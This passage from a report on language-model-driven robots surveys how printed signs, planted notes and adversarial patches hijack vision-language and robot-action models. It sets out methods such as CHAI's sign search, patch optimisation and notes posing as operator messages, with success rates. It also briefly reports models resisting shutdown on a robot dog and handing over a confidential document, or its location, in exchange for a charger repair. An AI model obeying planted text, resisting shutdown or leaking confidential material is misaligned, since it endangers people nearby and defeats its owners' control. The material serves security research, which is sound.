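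The model had only 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers expect stronger models to take on more. The result therefore doesn't mean that every model should do as little as possible. Berman and colleagues got mixed results with a robot arm when they had language models supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained to turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements. On tasks the VLA could already do, every supervisor made the results worse, and Mythos Preview did more damage than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled the VLA too often. On three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, Mythos Preview managed a significant share. So a strong supervisor helps when the VLA can't do the task alone and gets in the way when it can, and the difficulty is telling the two cases apart.

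### What the newest models can do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without presenting it as a robot model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the model's skill at three-dimensional design made people wonder whether it could control robots too. An OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

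GPT-6 Astra's navigation results in simulated buildings are much better than the older ones. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports 92% success at following written directions in a test called RxR. In another test, HM3D, the model found the requested object in 82% of searches, although it took long detours. The trained models described earlier scored 61% to 66% on a different test, R2R-CE, so the gap doesn't measure the improvement exactly, but the improvement is probably real.

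Real rooms were still difficult for language models. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), GPT-6-Astra controlled a wheeled robot with an arm and succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at navigation and search. It had no mapping software or collision detection, so better equipment might have raised the success rate considerably. With two fixed arms over a table, the same model succeeded in all 14 attempts at 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt and stacking cups. It tried most of those tasks only once, which is too few attempts to estimate how often each would work.

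Language models are still weak at touch, even when they control robot arms. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. In *VICTR* (2026), the model controlling a two-armed robot always identified the right objects and what to do with them, but it was weak at carrying out the movements. Opus 4.7 had the same problem with the beach ball, where it identified the right place to push from but pushed badly.

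Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots, though. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in that test before. It also did better at another task, following an instruction hidden on a red sticky note. The test counts obeying the note as a success, but a robot on patrol would often need to ignore instructions it finds written in its surroundings.

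None of these newer results comes from a robot dog, so they are only indirect evidence about what GPT-6.2 Astra would do with a Go2. The closest comparison may be a small drone, which also has to find its way around an office with a camera. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot* (2026), the AI-testing company Andon Labs had 15 models write software to find and follow a person. It compared each part of the software with a version its staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5's version followed the person more closely than the staff's did. But its three-dimensional model of the office contained errors, and it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

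Project Pilot also measured the gap between a model's best run and its typical one. At its best, Fable 5 matched the staff's version in four of the five parts, but on average it did so in only three. Across the models, typical performance was about six months behind best performance, so a single successful run published by a company may not be typical. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration in which Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 took instructions in everyday language and directed a Spot through the robot's programming interface. The demonstration shows that the combination can work, but it doesn't establish how often.

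*Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Dimensional, a company that makes software for AI-run robots, advertised a job paying $20 an hour to walk with its robot dogs. The job might include carrying them home, which suggests that the dogs were not fully reliable.

### Accidents without an attacker

In Project Fetch, the team using Claude drove a robot dog with a program that the model had largely written. The dog ran at the other team's table, where colleagues were sitting, because the team had not worked out that five seconds at one metre per second would take it that far.

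The people made the mistake in this case, but a model driving the robot could easily make the same one. Nothing between the program and the legs compared the planned distance with the space available, although the dog carried a lidar that could have measured that space. A person standing close enough to grab the robot had to stop it.

The same team also had a problem with colour. The organisers had given it a green ball, so it trained its detector to look for green balls. The detector worked well in testing, but when the ball lay on the green fake grass, the dog at first could not find it. Relying on colour in this way might delay a search for a ball by a few minutes, but it could be more serious in a patrol robot. A robot trained to recognise workers by their orange vests would miss anyone who had taken theirs off.

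In Berman and colleagues' office, the Go2 went wrong when the models misread the camera pictures. In one run, with a crosshair drawn on the picture, Opus 4.6 detected a small bin directly in front of the dog but classified it as left of the mark and therefore out of the way. The dog walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stepped in. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, was looking for the table with the blue X and mistook a chance reflection in a glass door for the table itself. The dog charged at the door, and again somebody had to stop it. A model that can't tell a table from its reflection is likely to have trouble with a printed picture of one as well.

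Outdoors, Miki and colleagues had to step in on a second hike, 2.38 km around a Swiss lake. The robot walked without help 97.5% of the time. In one interruption, the operator halted it as it approached the edge of the lake. Share of time is a generous measure, because stopping the robot takes only a few seconds, but walking into the water would end the hike.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest record of language models failing at everyday tasks with a robot. It put six models in charge of a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs and asked them to deliver butter around the office. Each model could drive, turn, take photographs, look at a map and send messages. The robot had no arms, so people loaded and unloaded its tray. For comparison, three people who had not seen the office layout operated the same robot through a web page.

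| Task | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages left near the exit | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left the desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone confirms taking the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks overall, while the people completed 95%. Each model had only five attempts at each task, and all six models are now more than a year old. Newer ones would probably do better at finding the kitchen. Claude Opus 4.1 reached it in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through the walls, and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after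 enough of these moves failed.

Failures in dealing with people may be harder to fix. No model detected that the person it was looking for had gone. Grok 4 announced the butter's arrival, then left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. This is merely annoying with butter, but a robot dog that delivers medicine or tools has to check whether the person has received them.

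The stairs were more dangerous, because models drove the robot down them until the researchers explained that it had wheels. After that, the models avoided stairs when they recognised them, but they often confused stairs with ramps and other surfaces. One model recognised the stairs and moved closer to photograph them as a warning, but it misjudged the movement and drove the robot off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that a developer can mention the wheels in the prompt but cannot list every physical limit that might matter. A robot dog has different limits, since it can climb stairs but can also fall down them.

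The researchers also looked at how models behaved when the robot could not recharge. During early development, the charging dock broke while the battery was running down, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 filled pages with mock error messages and lines from an imaginary musical. Newer models did not repeat this. The researchers then staged a low battery and a broken charger, and offered to repair the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on a colleague's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, perhaps without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the screen but gave the laptop's exact location, which would have been almost as useful to a thief.

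Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a model patrolling a room through a robot dog's camera resisted being shut down in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

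## Written instructions placed in the camera's view

A person can change what a camera-driven robot does by putting a written sign in front of it. In tests with a small robotic car, printed signs caused GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to output commands to keep driving towards an obstacle in about nine out of ten pictures. Success rates in other experiments ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and what the researchers counted as success. Nearly all of these experiments used models that are now old, and nobody appears to have published such a test on a robot dog.

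Written words can easily mislead vision models even when no robot is involved. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites tests of 99 vision-language models in which misleading writing in the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. When a model drives a robot, the same kind of mistake can make the robot move in the wrong way.

### From a sign to a wrong turn

In the warehouse example, the camera photographs the intruder's notice, and the driving model receives the picture along with the owner's instructions. Because of the notice, the model outputs "turn left" instead of "move forward". A program converts that output into a motion command, and the dog walks off its route.

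The model makes the only mistake in this attack. The camera records a real sign, the model's answer has the right format, and the motion command is an ordinary one. The intruder therefore needs no password, network connection or access to the robot's software. Encrypting the robot's messages doesn't help, because every message is genuine.

The attack often fails, though. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) gave a driving model pictures of pedestrians on a crossing and a person holding up a sign with an instruction for the car to go. The model correctly kept the car where it was. When the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours but kept the same word, the model directed the car to drive on.

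### How CHAI designs a sign

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for finding signs that reliably hijack robots run by AI. It began as a graduate student's idea in a security course, according to UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works.

Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker has some photographs of the scene and can send pictures to the same model that the robot uses, which is easy if anyone can pay to use that model. He sees only the model's answers, not its internal numbers. They also assume that he knows the text instructions the robot's owner gives the model, which is generous to the attacker because owners may keep those private.

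The attacker then looks for the sign that produces the answer he wants in as many photographs as possible:

maximise over π: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ; π)) = yᵢ ], for i = 1 to n.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example with a car |
|---|---|---|
| Iᵢ | Photograph number i, out of n | The road ahead, with something in the way |
| p | The owner's text instructions to the model | Questions about the scene and a list of permitted actions |
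| π | The design of the sign: its words and its colours | A short phrase in yellow on green |
| g(Iᵢ; π) | Photograph i with the sign pasted in | The same road with the sign beside it |
| f | The model, which turns instructions and a picture into an answer | GPT-4o |
| yᵢ | The answer the attacker wants for photograph i | "Proceed" |
| 1[ … ] | 1 if the model gives that answer, otherwise 0 | 1 if it answers "proceed" |

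The attack success rate is the sum divided by n. The design π must be the same for every photograph because the attacker can't know exactly where the robot will be when it takes the picture.

When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each photograph of a drone's landing site, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 84% of those photographs but in only 48% of new ones. A single sign designed for all the photographs caused wrong answers in 73% of them and in 71% of new ones. The single sign is the bigger threat to a walking robot, because the robot's view changes with every step.

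The search has two stages, the first of which chooses the words. A second language model, GPT-4, receives the task and the attacker's aim and suggests a short phrase. A program pastes the phrase into the photographs in plain, high-contrast colours, sends them to the target model, and feeds back to GPT-4 how well the phrase worked, so that GPT-4 can suggest another. To limit the cost, the researchers stopped at ten phrases.

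The second stage chooses a phrase and its colours together. Ten phrases and a free choice of colour for the letters and the background give about 2.8 quadrillion possible signs (10 × 256⁶). The program searches them using the cross-entropy method. It tries a random sample, keeps the signs that worked best, and draws its next sample mostly from similar ones. Over many rounds, the samples become concentrated on designs that work.

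### Words matter more than colours

Burbano and colleagues removed each stage in turn to find out which contributes more. They did this with GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model, on three tasks that used simulated scenes or street photographs: a drone choosing a roof to land on, a drone looking for a particular police car, and a car waiting at a crossing.

| Task | Model | Tuned colours, unsearched words | Searched words, plain colours | Both stages |
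|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Finding a police car | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Finding a police car | InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Crossing | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Crossing | InternVL | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

In all six rows, good words in plain colours beat weaker words in tuned colours. Colours can still matter a lot. In the first row, adding the second stage nearly tripled the success rate, though part of that gain may come from the words, since the plain-colour tests covered every phrase on the list while the full search could settle on the best one.

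The written words can be a false statement instead of an order. In the police-car task, a false label on an ordinary car led the drone's model to identify it as the car the drone was looking for. In the landing task, a sign labeled the dangerous roof as safe. A model that refused all orders from strangers could still act on false statements like these.

### The test on a real robotic car

The researchers then printed their signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car. A second car blocked the way, so the correct answer was to stop. The sign was on that car or beside it.

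| Model | No sign | Sign on the blocking car | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

These figures are the share of pictures for which the model answered "proceed". They are not collision rates, because a car that got one wrong answer might still get a right one in time to stop. The researchers also didn't include a harmless sign in the comparison. For the runs without an attack, they removed the sign and whatever held it, so some of the difference could come from having an odd object in view rather than from the words on it.

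The test closest to a full journey was a simulated drone landing. The drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs, even as its height and angle and the lighting changed.

InternVL was harder to mislead than GPT-4o on the real car, even though it made more mistakes without a sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o did worse under attack because it reads text better. This fits the earlier observation that stronger models can be more vulnerable to planted signs.

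GPT-4o recognized the danger but gave the sign more weight. In one explanation, it described the robotic car in front, quoted the sign, and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told its own car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Better obstacle recognition alone would therefore probably not have prevented the mistake.

### Mentioning a note and obeying it

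In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why models obey written instructions. They photographed a real table from above, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a robot arm. A model had to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket, and a printed note on the table was meant to change that plan. The arm never moved, because the researchers were testing only the model's decisions.

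The researchers tested 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting on three models, using three table layouts, three versions of the operator's command and ten repeats of each combination, for a total of 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never produced a wrong plan, so the mere presence of a note was not the cause.

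The averages conceal large differences between notes:

| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label naming a basket as the place for things | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20% | 0–38% | 0–6% |
| Direct contradiction of the command | 20–40% | 23–47% | 5–9% |
| Notice posing as an operator, system or safety message | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the command. A more detailed command did not protect the robot. Notes with new sorting rules never worked when the operator only named the blue basket, but they sometimes worked when the operator had explained the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

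The average success rate understates the risk because an attacker needs only one note that works. One notice posing as an operator's order succeeded 80% of the time on average across the three models. Even if it worked every time on the other two, it must have worked at least 40% of the time on Qwen, where the overall success rate was only 5%.

The researchers also checked whether each model mentioned the note when explaining its plan. The chance of a successful attack is the sum of two parts:

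P(success) = P(mention) × P(success given mention) + P(no mention) × P(success given no mention).

The model mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so the second part is close to zero. That leaves

P(success) ≈ P(mention) × P(obey once mentioned).

GPT-4o obeyed 76.7% of the notes it mentioned. Since the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time, it should have mentioned the note in 27.0 / 76.7, or about 35.2%, of trials. The measured figure was 35.1%. The other two models also fit:

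| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed once mentioned | Product | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The match is expected because the formula follows from how the researchers defined the terms, but the formula is useful for comparing models. Attacks succeeded at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, though Gemini mentioned notes more often and obeyed them less. Qwen's advantage came mostly from obeying notes less often. If GPT-4o had mentioned notes as rarely as Qwen but kept its own rate of obedience, attacks would still have succeeded 18.6% of the time. If it had obeyed as rarely as Qwen but kept its own rate of mentioning notes, they would have succeeded only 7.3% of the time.

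Samarakoon and colleagues go a little too far in treating a mention of a note as a sign that the model paid attention to it. The answer format had the model write its explanation after it had already chosen the object and basket. A model could also read a note and dismiss it without mentioning it, so the first column probably understates how often the models read the notes.

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) found a similar division in tests that included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack's success depended on whether the model could read the text in the image and whether it then refused to comply. Models can also ignore signs they should obey. In a test from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model obeyed an advertisement in one picture and ignored a road-closure sign in another.

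### Distance, angle and blur

A sign can mislead a model only if the model can read it. Ling, Hu and colleagues measured this with a real wheeled vehicle in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026). The attacker in their study knows only public information, such as the robot's name. He doesn't know what the owner has asked the robot to do, and he can't test signs on it beforehand.

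In this method, a language model first writes about a hundred phrases. A freely available vision model then tests which phrase is easiest to read in sample pictures, and another estimates which part of the scene attracts the most attention. In a small demonstration, four models all ignored a sign that used a different robot name and obeyed one that used the name they had been given.

On the real vehicle, the attack succeeded in 80% to 98% of tests with six models. Any reply that contained the attacker's chosen word counted as a success, even if the model had quoted the sign and then refused to obey it, so the share of wrong moves may have been lower.

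The effect of viewing conditions is clearer because the scoring was the same throughout. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate was 93% at one metre, 82% at three metres and 36% at five. The sign worked 93% of the time when seen head-on, 69% at an angle of 45 degrees and 12% at 60 degrees. At 60 degrees, the attack worked no more than 31% of the time on any of the six models, although Ling and colleagues call it highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Darkness made little difference with GPT-4o, but driving over rough grass blurred the pictures and cut the attack's success rate to 30%.

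The Go2 robot dog is only 40 cm tall, so a notice 1.5 metres up a wall is at least 1.1 metres above its camera. The dog would look up at the notice at about 48 degrees from one metre away and about 20 degrees from three metres away, where the letters would appear smaller. Its steps also shake the camera. Rates measured on a wheeled vehicle may therefore be too high for a dog passing a notice at human eye level.

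A dog walking at 0.5 metres per second covers the last four metres to a sign in eight seconds. If its model takes about five seconds to answer, the model will probably get only one or two readable pictures of the sign.

Signs can also slow the model down. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text in the scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, so a moving robot would travel further while acting on an outdated image.

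### Tests that skip the camera

Some researchers insert the hostile text directly into the model's input. This is quicker than printing signs. It also removes the effects of distance, angle and blur, so the test measures only whether the model obeys the text.

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested hostile text on two navigation programs, one indoor and one outdoor. Software rewrote the text repeatedly, using feedback from a copy of the indoor program. The final text made missions fail in 75% of tests on the indoor program and 100% on the outdoor one. The rewriting mattered because a plain hostile instruction had never worked on the indoor program when it ran on GPT-4.

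Making a mission fail is an easy goal, however, because the attacker doesn't have to send the robot anywhere in particular. The indoor program also performed poorly without any attack, scoring between 14 and 20 on a 100-point measure that rewards reaching the destination by a short route. The outdoor program normally succeeded every time, but the researchers counted any deviation as a complete failure. The indoor tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are even older than GPT-4o.

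In August 2026, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested robots controlled by GPT-4o-mini in a simulated kitchen (*When Prompts Control Robots*, 2026). They added hostile text to the list of things a robot had observed, as if its camera had read a notice. They call the attacks' success rates an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the words. Better wording could still raise the rates.

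The robot's job was to put food in the fridge, but text in the camera's view told it to break a mug and an egg. On average, the robot did 20% of this damage when the text was a bare order and 70% when it was a made-up kitchen notice giving a plausible reason. Longer sabotage was harder to cause, as three wordings that averaged 63% on the two breakages averaged 15% on a four-step sequence that ended with a knife in the microwave.

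The attack could spread from one robot to another. In tests with two robots, the second joined in the damage in all five runs when the text appeared among the first robot's observations, but the first never joined in when the text appeared among the second's. With three robots, text given to the first affected each of the others in three of five runs, while text given to the last affected neither of the others.

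Nagaraja and colleagues explain this by saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reads the second robot's text. That seems unlikely, because the model received all the observations in one prompt before it wrote its answer. Their results suggest another explanation, since the model tended to give the destructive work to the second robot even when both had received the text. With five runs per test, neither explanation is certain.

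The spread could make an attack harder to notice. When the first robot received the text, in three of five runs the pair finished the real job and also did some of the damage. An owner who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have found nothing wrong.

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested a design in which a separate program extracts any writing from a picture and passes it to a language model as text. A simulated wheeled robot had to go to one zone, and hostile text, worded in three ways, directed it to another. A model's size did not predict whether it would follow the hostile text. Two of the five models, with about 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, followed all three wordings every time. Two others, with 7 billion and 8 billion, never followed the plainest wording but always followed the other two.

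Dorzhiev ran each test 100 times, but with settings that minimized randomness, so most runs repeated the same answer. A rate of 0% or 100% therefore mainly reflects how one model responds to one sentence.

### Why the success rates differ so much

| Study | How the words reached the model | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues, robotic car | Printed sign | Answering "proceed" | 42–93% |
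| Samarakoon and colleagues | Printed note | Choosing what the attacker wanted | 5–29% |
| Ling and colleagues, real vehicle | Printed sign | Using the attacker's word in the reply | 80–98% |
| Liu, He and colleagues | Inserted text | Mission failure | 75–100% |
| Nagaraja and colleagues, one robot | Inserted text | Share of the two breakages, by wording | 20–70% |
| Dorzhiev | Text extracted from a picture | Moving to the wrong zone | 0–100% |

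One reason for the gap between 27% and 88% for GPT-4o is how the signs were chosen. Samarakoon's figures average 20 handwritten ideas, including some that never worked, while the car tests used only signs selected by a search. The gap therefore reflects the difference in signs more than the difference in robots.

The owner's request also affects whether the text misleads the robot. The car's model had to judge whether the way was clear, and the sign gave it a reason to think so. The sorting model already had an order naming the right basket, so the note had to override it. Labels alone never worked in the sorting task, although a false statement was enough to mislead the drone choosing a roof.

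Some models also respond differently to typed words than to words in images. In *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), typed attacks were about five times as effective against GPT-4o as attacks written in images, and about twice as effective against Claude. The two were about equally effective against Qwen3-VL and Mistral. Tests that use typed text may therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of a sign for one model and be fairly accurate for another.

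### Newer models and robot dogs

Most of these experiments used models far behind the current ones. Burbano's team used GPT-4o and a small open model from 2024, and the newest models in Samarakoon's tests date from 2025. The results show that the attack can work on pictures from a real camera, but not how often it would work on a robot bought today.

The best recent evidence comes from a test that used documents instead of robots. In *Repeat-After-Me* (September 2026), Chen, Tsai and colleagues gave three newer models a picture of a document and an ordinary question about it. The picture included a line of text meant to make the model send a particular command to another program. The attack counted as successful only if the model sent that exact command.

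| Model | Plain written instruction | After automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% |

Newer models thus ignored most simple instructions in pictures, but an attacker could still succeed by repeatedly rewriting the text. This took up to 1,600 attempts per picture, each with feedback from the model. When Chen and colleagues used a finished text with a different picture and question, its success rate fell to 30% on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A robot dog takes a new picture every few seconds, so these lower rates may better indicate how often a sign could work.

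Even so, they don't transfer directly to robots. Misleading a robot could be easier, because the attacker may need the model to give only one of four permitted answers, such as "turn left", instead of a long command with every detail correct. It could also be harder, because the writing has to stay readable despite distance, angle and blur.

None of these tests included the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's success with the sticky note doesn't show whether it would follow a stranger's note that contradicted its owner's orders.

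Tests on robot dogs are lacking, although suitable machines exist. The Go2 in *Dual-Anchoring* sends camera pictures to a remote model and carries out the moves the model returns, which is all the attack requires. *Structure over Reasoning* also put a vision-language model on a Go2, but its model mostly rates directions, so a sign would have less direct control over the robot. Neither project reports trying hostile signs. The closest evidence from a legged robot is still the Alpine hiking team's experiment with pallets on grass, in which the researchers' own signs determined which surface the robot walked on.

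## Image patterns that mislead without words

A printed pattern with no readable message, called an adversarial patch, can make a robot do the wrong thing. In one test from November 2026, such a patch cut a robot arm's success at a simple task from 19 of 20 attempts to 5. Making a patch usually takes more knowledge and computing power than making a written sign, and patches often fail when the robot runs a different model from the one they were designed for. Nearly all the tests used robot arms on tables. Nobody appears to have published a test of a printed patch on a walking robot.

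### Making a patch

The attacker first chooses where to put the patch, such as on a wall, on the table under the objects or, as in *When Alignment Fails* (2025), on the robot itself. This determines which part of the camera image he controls. He then adjusts the colours in that part over hundreds or thousands of rounds to push the model's action further from the correct one.

With a full copy of the model, he can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and adjust all the pixels at once in the most damaging direction. But a patch tuned to a single picture is likely to fail when the camera moves, so he averages the error over many pictures and many simulated views of the patch:

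maximise over δ: average over x and T of ‖ f(c, P(x, T(δ))) − a ‖², with area(δ) ≤ ρ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The patch, meaning the colour of every pixel in it |
| x | A camera picture from the attacker's collection |
| T | A random change of position, angle, size or lighting |
| P(x, T(δ)) | Picture x with the changed patch pasted in |
| c | The owner's instruction |
| f | The model, which turns an instruction and a picture into an action |
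| a | The correct action for picture x |
| ‖ … ‖² | The squared distance between two actions |
| ρ | The largest area the patch may cover |

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses an objective of this kind, with random positions, skews and rotations. To cause a particular action, the attacker replaces *a* with that action and minimizes the distance. If the driving model picks from a few moves, the attacker would instead raise the probability of a wrong move.

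Averaging over viewpoints makes a large difference. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) put patterns on a simulated television and counted how often a vision model missed the television from 100 new viewpoints.

| Pattern on the television | Views in which the model missed it |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Random colours | 30% |
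| Tuned on flat images | 74% |
| Tuned over many viewpoints | 89% |
| Tuned over many viewpoints, with adjusted transparency | 98% |

A printed patch needs further corrections. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how a flat sheet on a table would look from the robot's camera, and trained a small model to predict how printing and photographing the patch would change its colours.

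### From picture to motors

The driving models described so far mostly return something a person can read, such as "turn left" or a point in the picture. A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually returns only movements. For each step of an arm's motion, it might output three numbers for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. With no written plan in which someone could notice a mistake, the error goes straight to the motors.

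Small errors probably also matter more for a VLA than for a driving model that chooses between commands. A pattern that slightly raises the driving model's score for "left" has no effect unless "left" becomes the top choice. If a pattern shifts a VLA's output by a centimetre, the gripper moves a centimetre off course, the next picture is taken from the wrong position, and the error can grow.

Some VLAs write a plan before they move, which gives attackers another target. Huang and colleagues gave one such model, GraspVLA, the instruction for one task and the plan for another. It carried out the planned task 94% of the time and never carried out the instructed one. The plan and the instruction influenced the other two models they tested about equally. In simulation, patches designed to corrupt both the plan and the movements made the three models do the attacker's task in 53% of runs, compared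 with 5% for patches aimed only at the movements.

A defender can also compare a written plan with the owner's instruction. In the *TRAP* tests, simple programs that did this rejected 87% to 93% of the attacks but also 13% to 23% of legitimate plans, so a robot that stopped at every rejection would be hard to use.

### Wrong movements, freezing and a different task

An attacker's easiest aim is to make the robot fail in any way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, did this by placing a patterned ball of 3 cm radius on the table where a two-armed robot was working. Their program designed the pattern using only the model's outputs. It changed all the colours at random, ran the robot in simulation with that change and with its opposite, and adjusted the pattern in the direction that hurt the robot's performance more. The search took about a week on a data-centre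 processor.

On the real robot, the ball lowered average success across five tasks from 43% to 18% with one VLA, and from 60% to 28% with another. Yang and colleagues compared these runs with runs that had no ball on the table, so part of the drop may come from having any strange object in view. Testing a plain ball would have shown how much. In cluttered simulated scenes, success fell to about 2%, but it was only about 35% to begin with.

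A patch can also make the robot stop. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) computed single images that made VLAs ignore a wide range of instructions and stay still. One of the models in the *TRAP* tests froze without anyone intending it. When the patch covered 1.9% of the picture, the robot mostly did its owner's task. At 2.6% it barely moved, and with larger patches it increasingly did the attacker's task. In the warehouse example, a patrol dog that stands still would suit the intruder about as well as one that leaves.

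The hardest attack is to make the robot carry out a different task from start to finish. In the real-world *TRAP* test, the owner told a robot arm to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. With a patch lying flat on the table, the model's plan went wrong at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm picked up the knife in only 5. When the researchers used the patch as a tablecloth with objects on top, the arm picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials.

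One reason these attacks fail is that the patch moves the robot into positions the attacker did not prepare for. Attackers usually tune the patch on recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task correctly. Once the real robot drifts away from the recorded positions, the recordings no longer show what it should do next.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, dealt with this by running the robot with the unfinished patch and recording where it ended up. They then asked the model under attack what movements it would make from there if its owner had ordered the attacker's task. They used those movements as the target, adjusting the patch so that the model would make them under the original order, and repeated the cycle.

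In the real-world test, a small robot arm had to pick up a toy bee, and a patch on the wall was meant to make it take a watch instead. The new method succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the older one in 4, a gap that chance could easily produce. Simulations gave better evidence of an improvement, though a modest one. Across five models, patches made with the new method succeeded in 54% of runs on the layouts used to design them, compared with 47% for the older method. Random noise never succeeded. When the attacker could alter the whole picture digitally, the new method succeeded in 85% of runs and the older one in 47%, so limiting the attacker to a small patch removed most of the new method's advantage.

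Redirection can also depend on the exact wording of the owner's order. With one model, rewording the order cut the new method's success rate from 73% to 20%. Redirection is easier for an attacker who can alter the order itself. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) redirected robots with small changes to the typed text, such as a misspelling.

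### What the attacker has to know

Both redirection methods need a full copy of the model, including its weights. An attacker can realistically get one if the VLA is available for anyone to download. But many owners retrain a downloaded model for their own robot, and redirecting patches work much less well even on closely related versions. In the *TRAP* tests, the success rate fell from 48% to 18% when a patch made for one model was used on its sister version, and from 33% to 9% for another model. Ye and colleagues got at most 12%.

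Other researchers have tried to reduce what the attacker needs. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, made patches using only the first part of a robot's run. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes an attacker who can send pictures to the model and see only the movements it returns. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that a patch linked to a chosen object can disrupt robots running models the attacker never examined.

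Patches that only disrupt the robot transfer better. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, designed seven kinds of patch on one set of simulated tasks and tried them on three others. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, completed 53% to 73% of those other tasks without a patch, and 10% or less with any of the patches. A second model, π0, was much harder to disrupt. Two of the three patches tried on it had little effect on most tasks, but the third cut success on one set from 95% to 25%.

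### Comparing the picture with the joints

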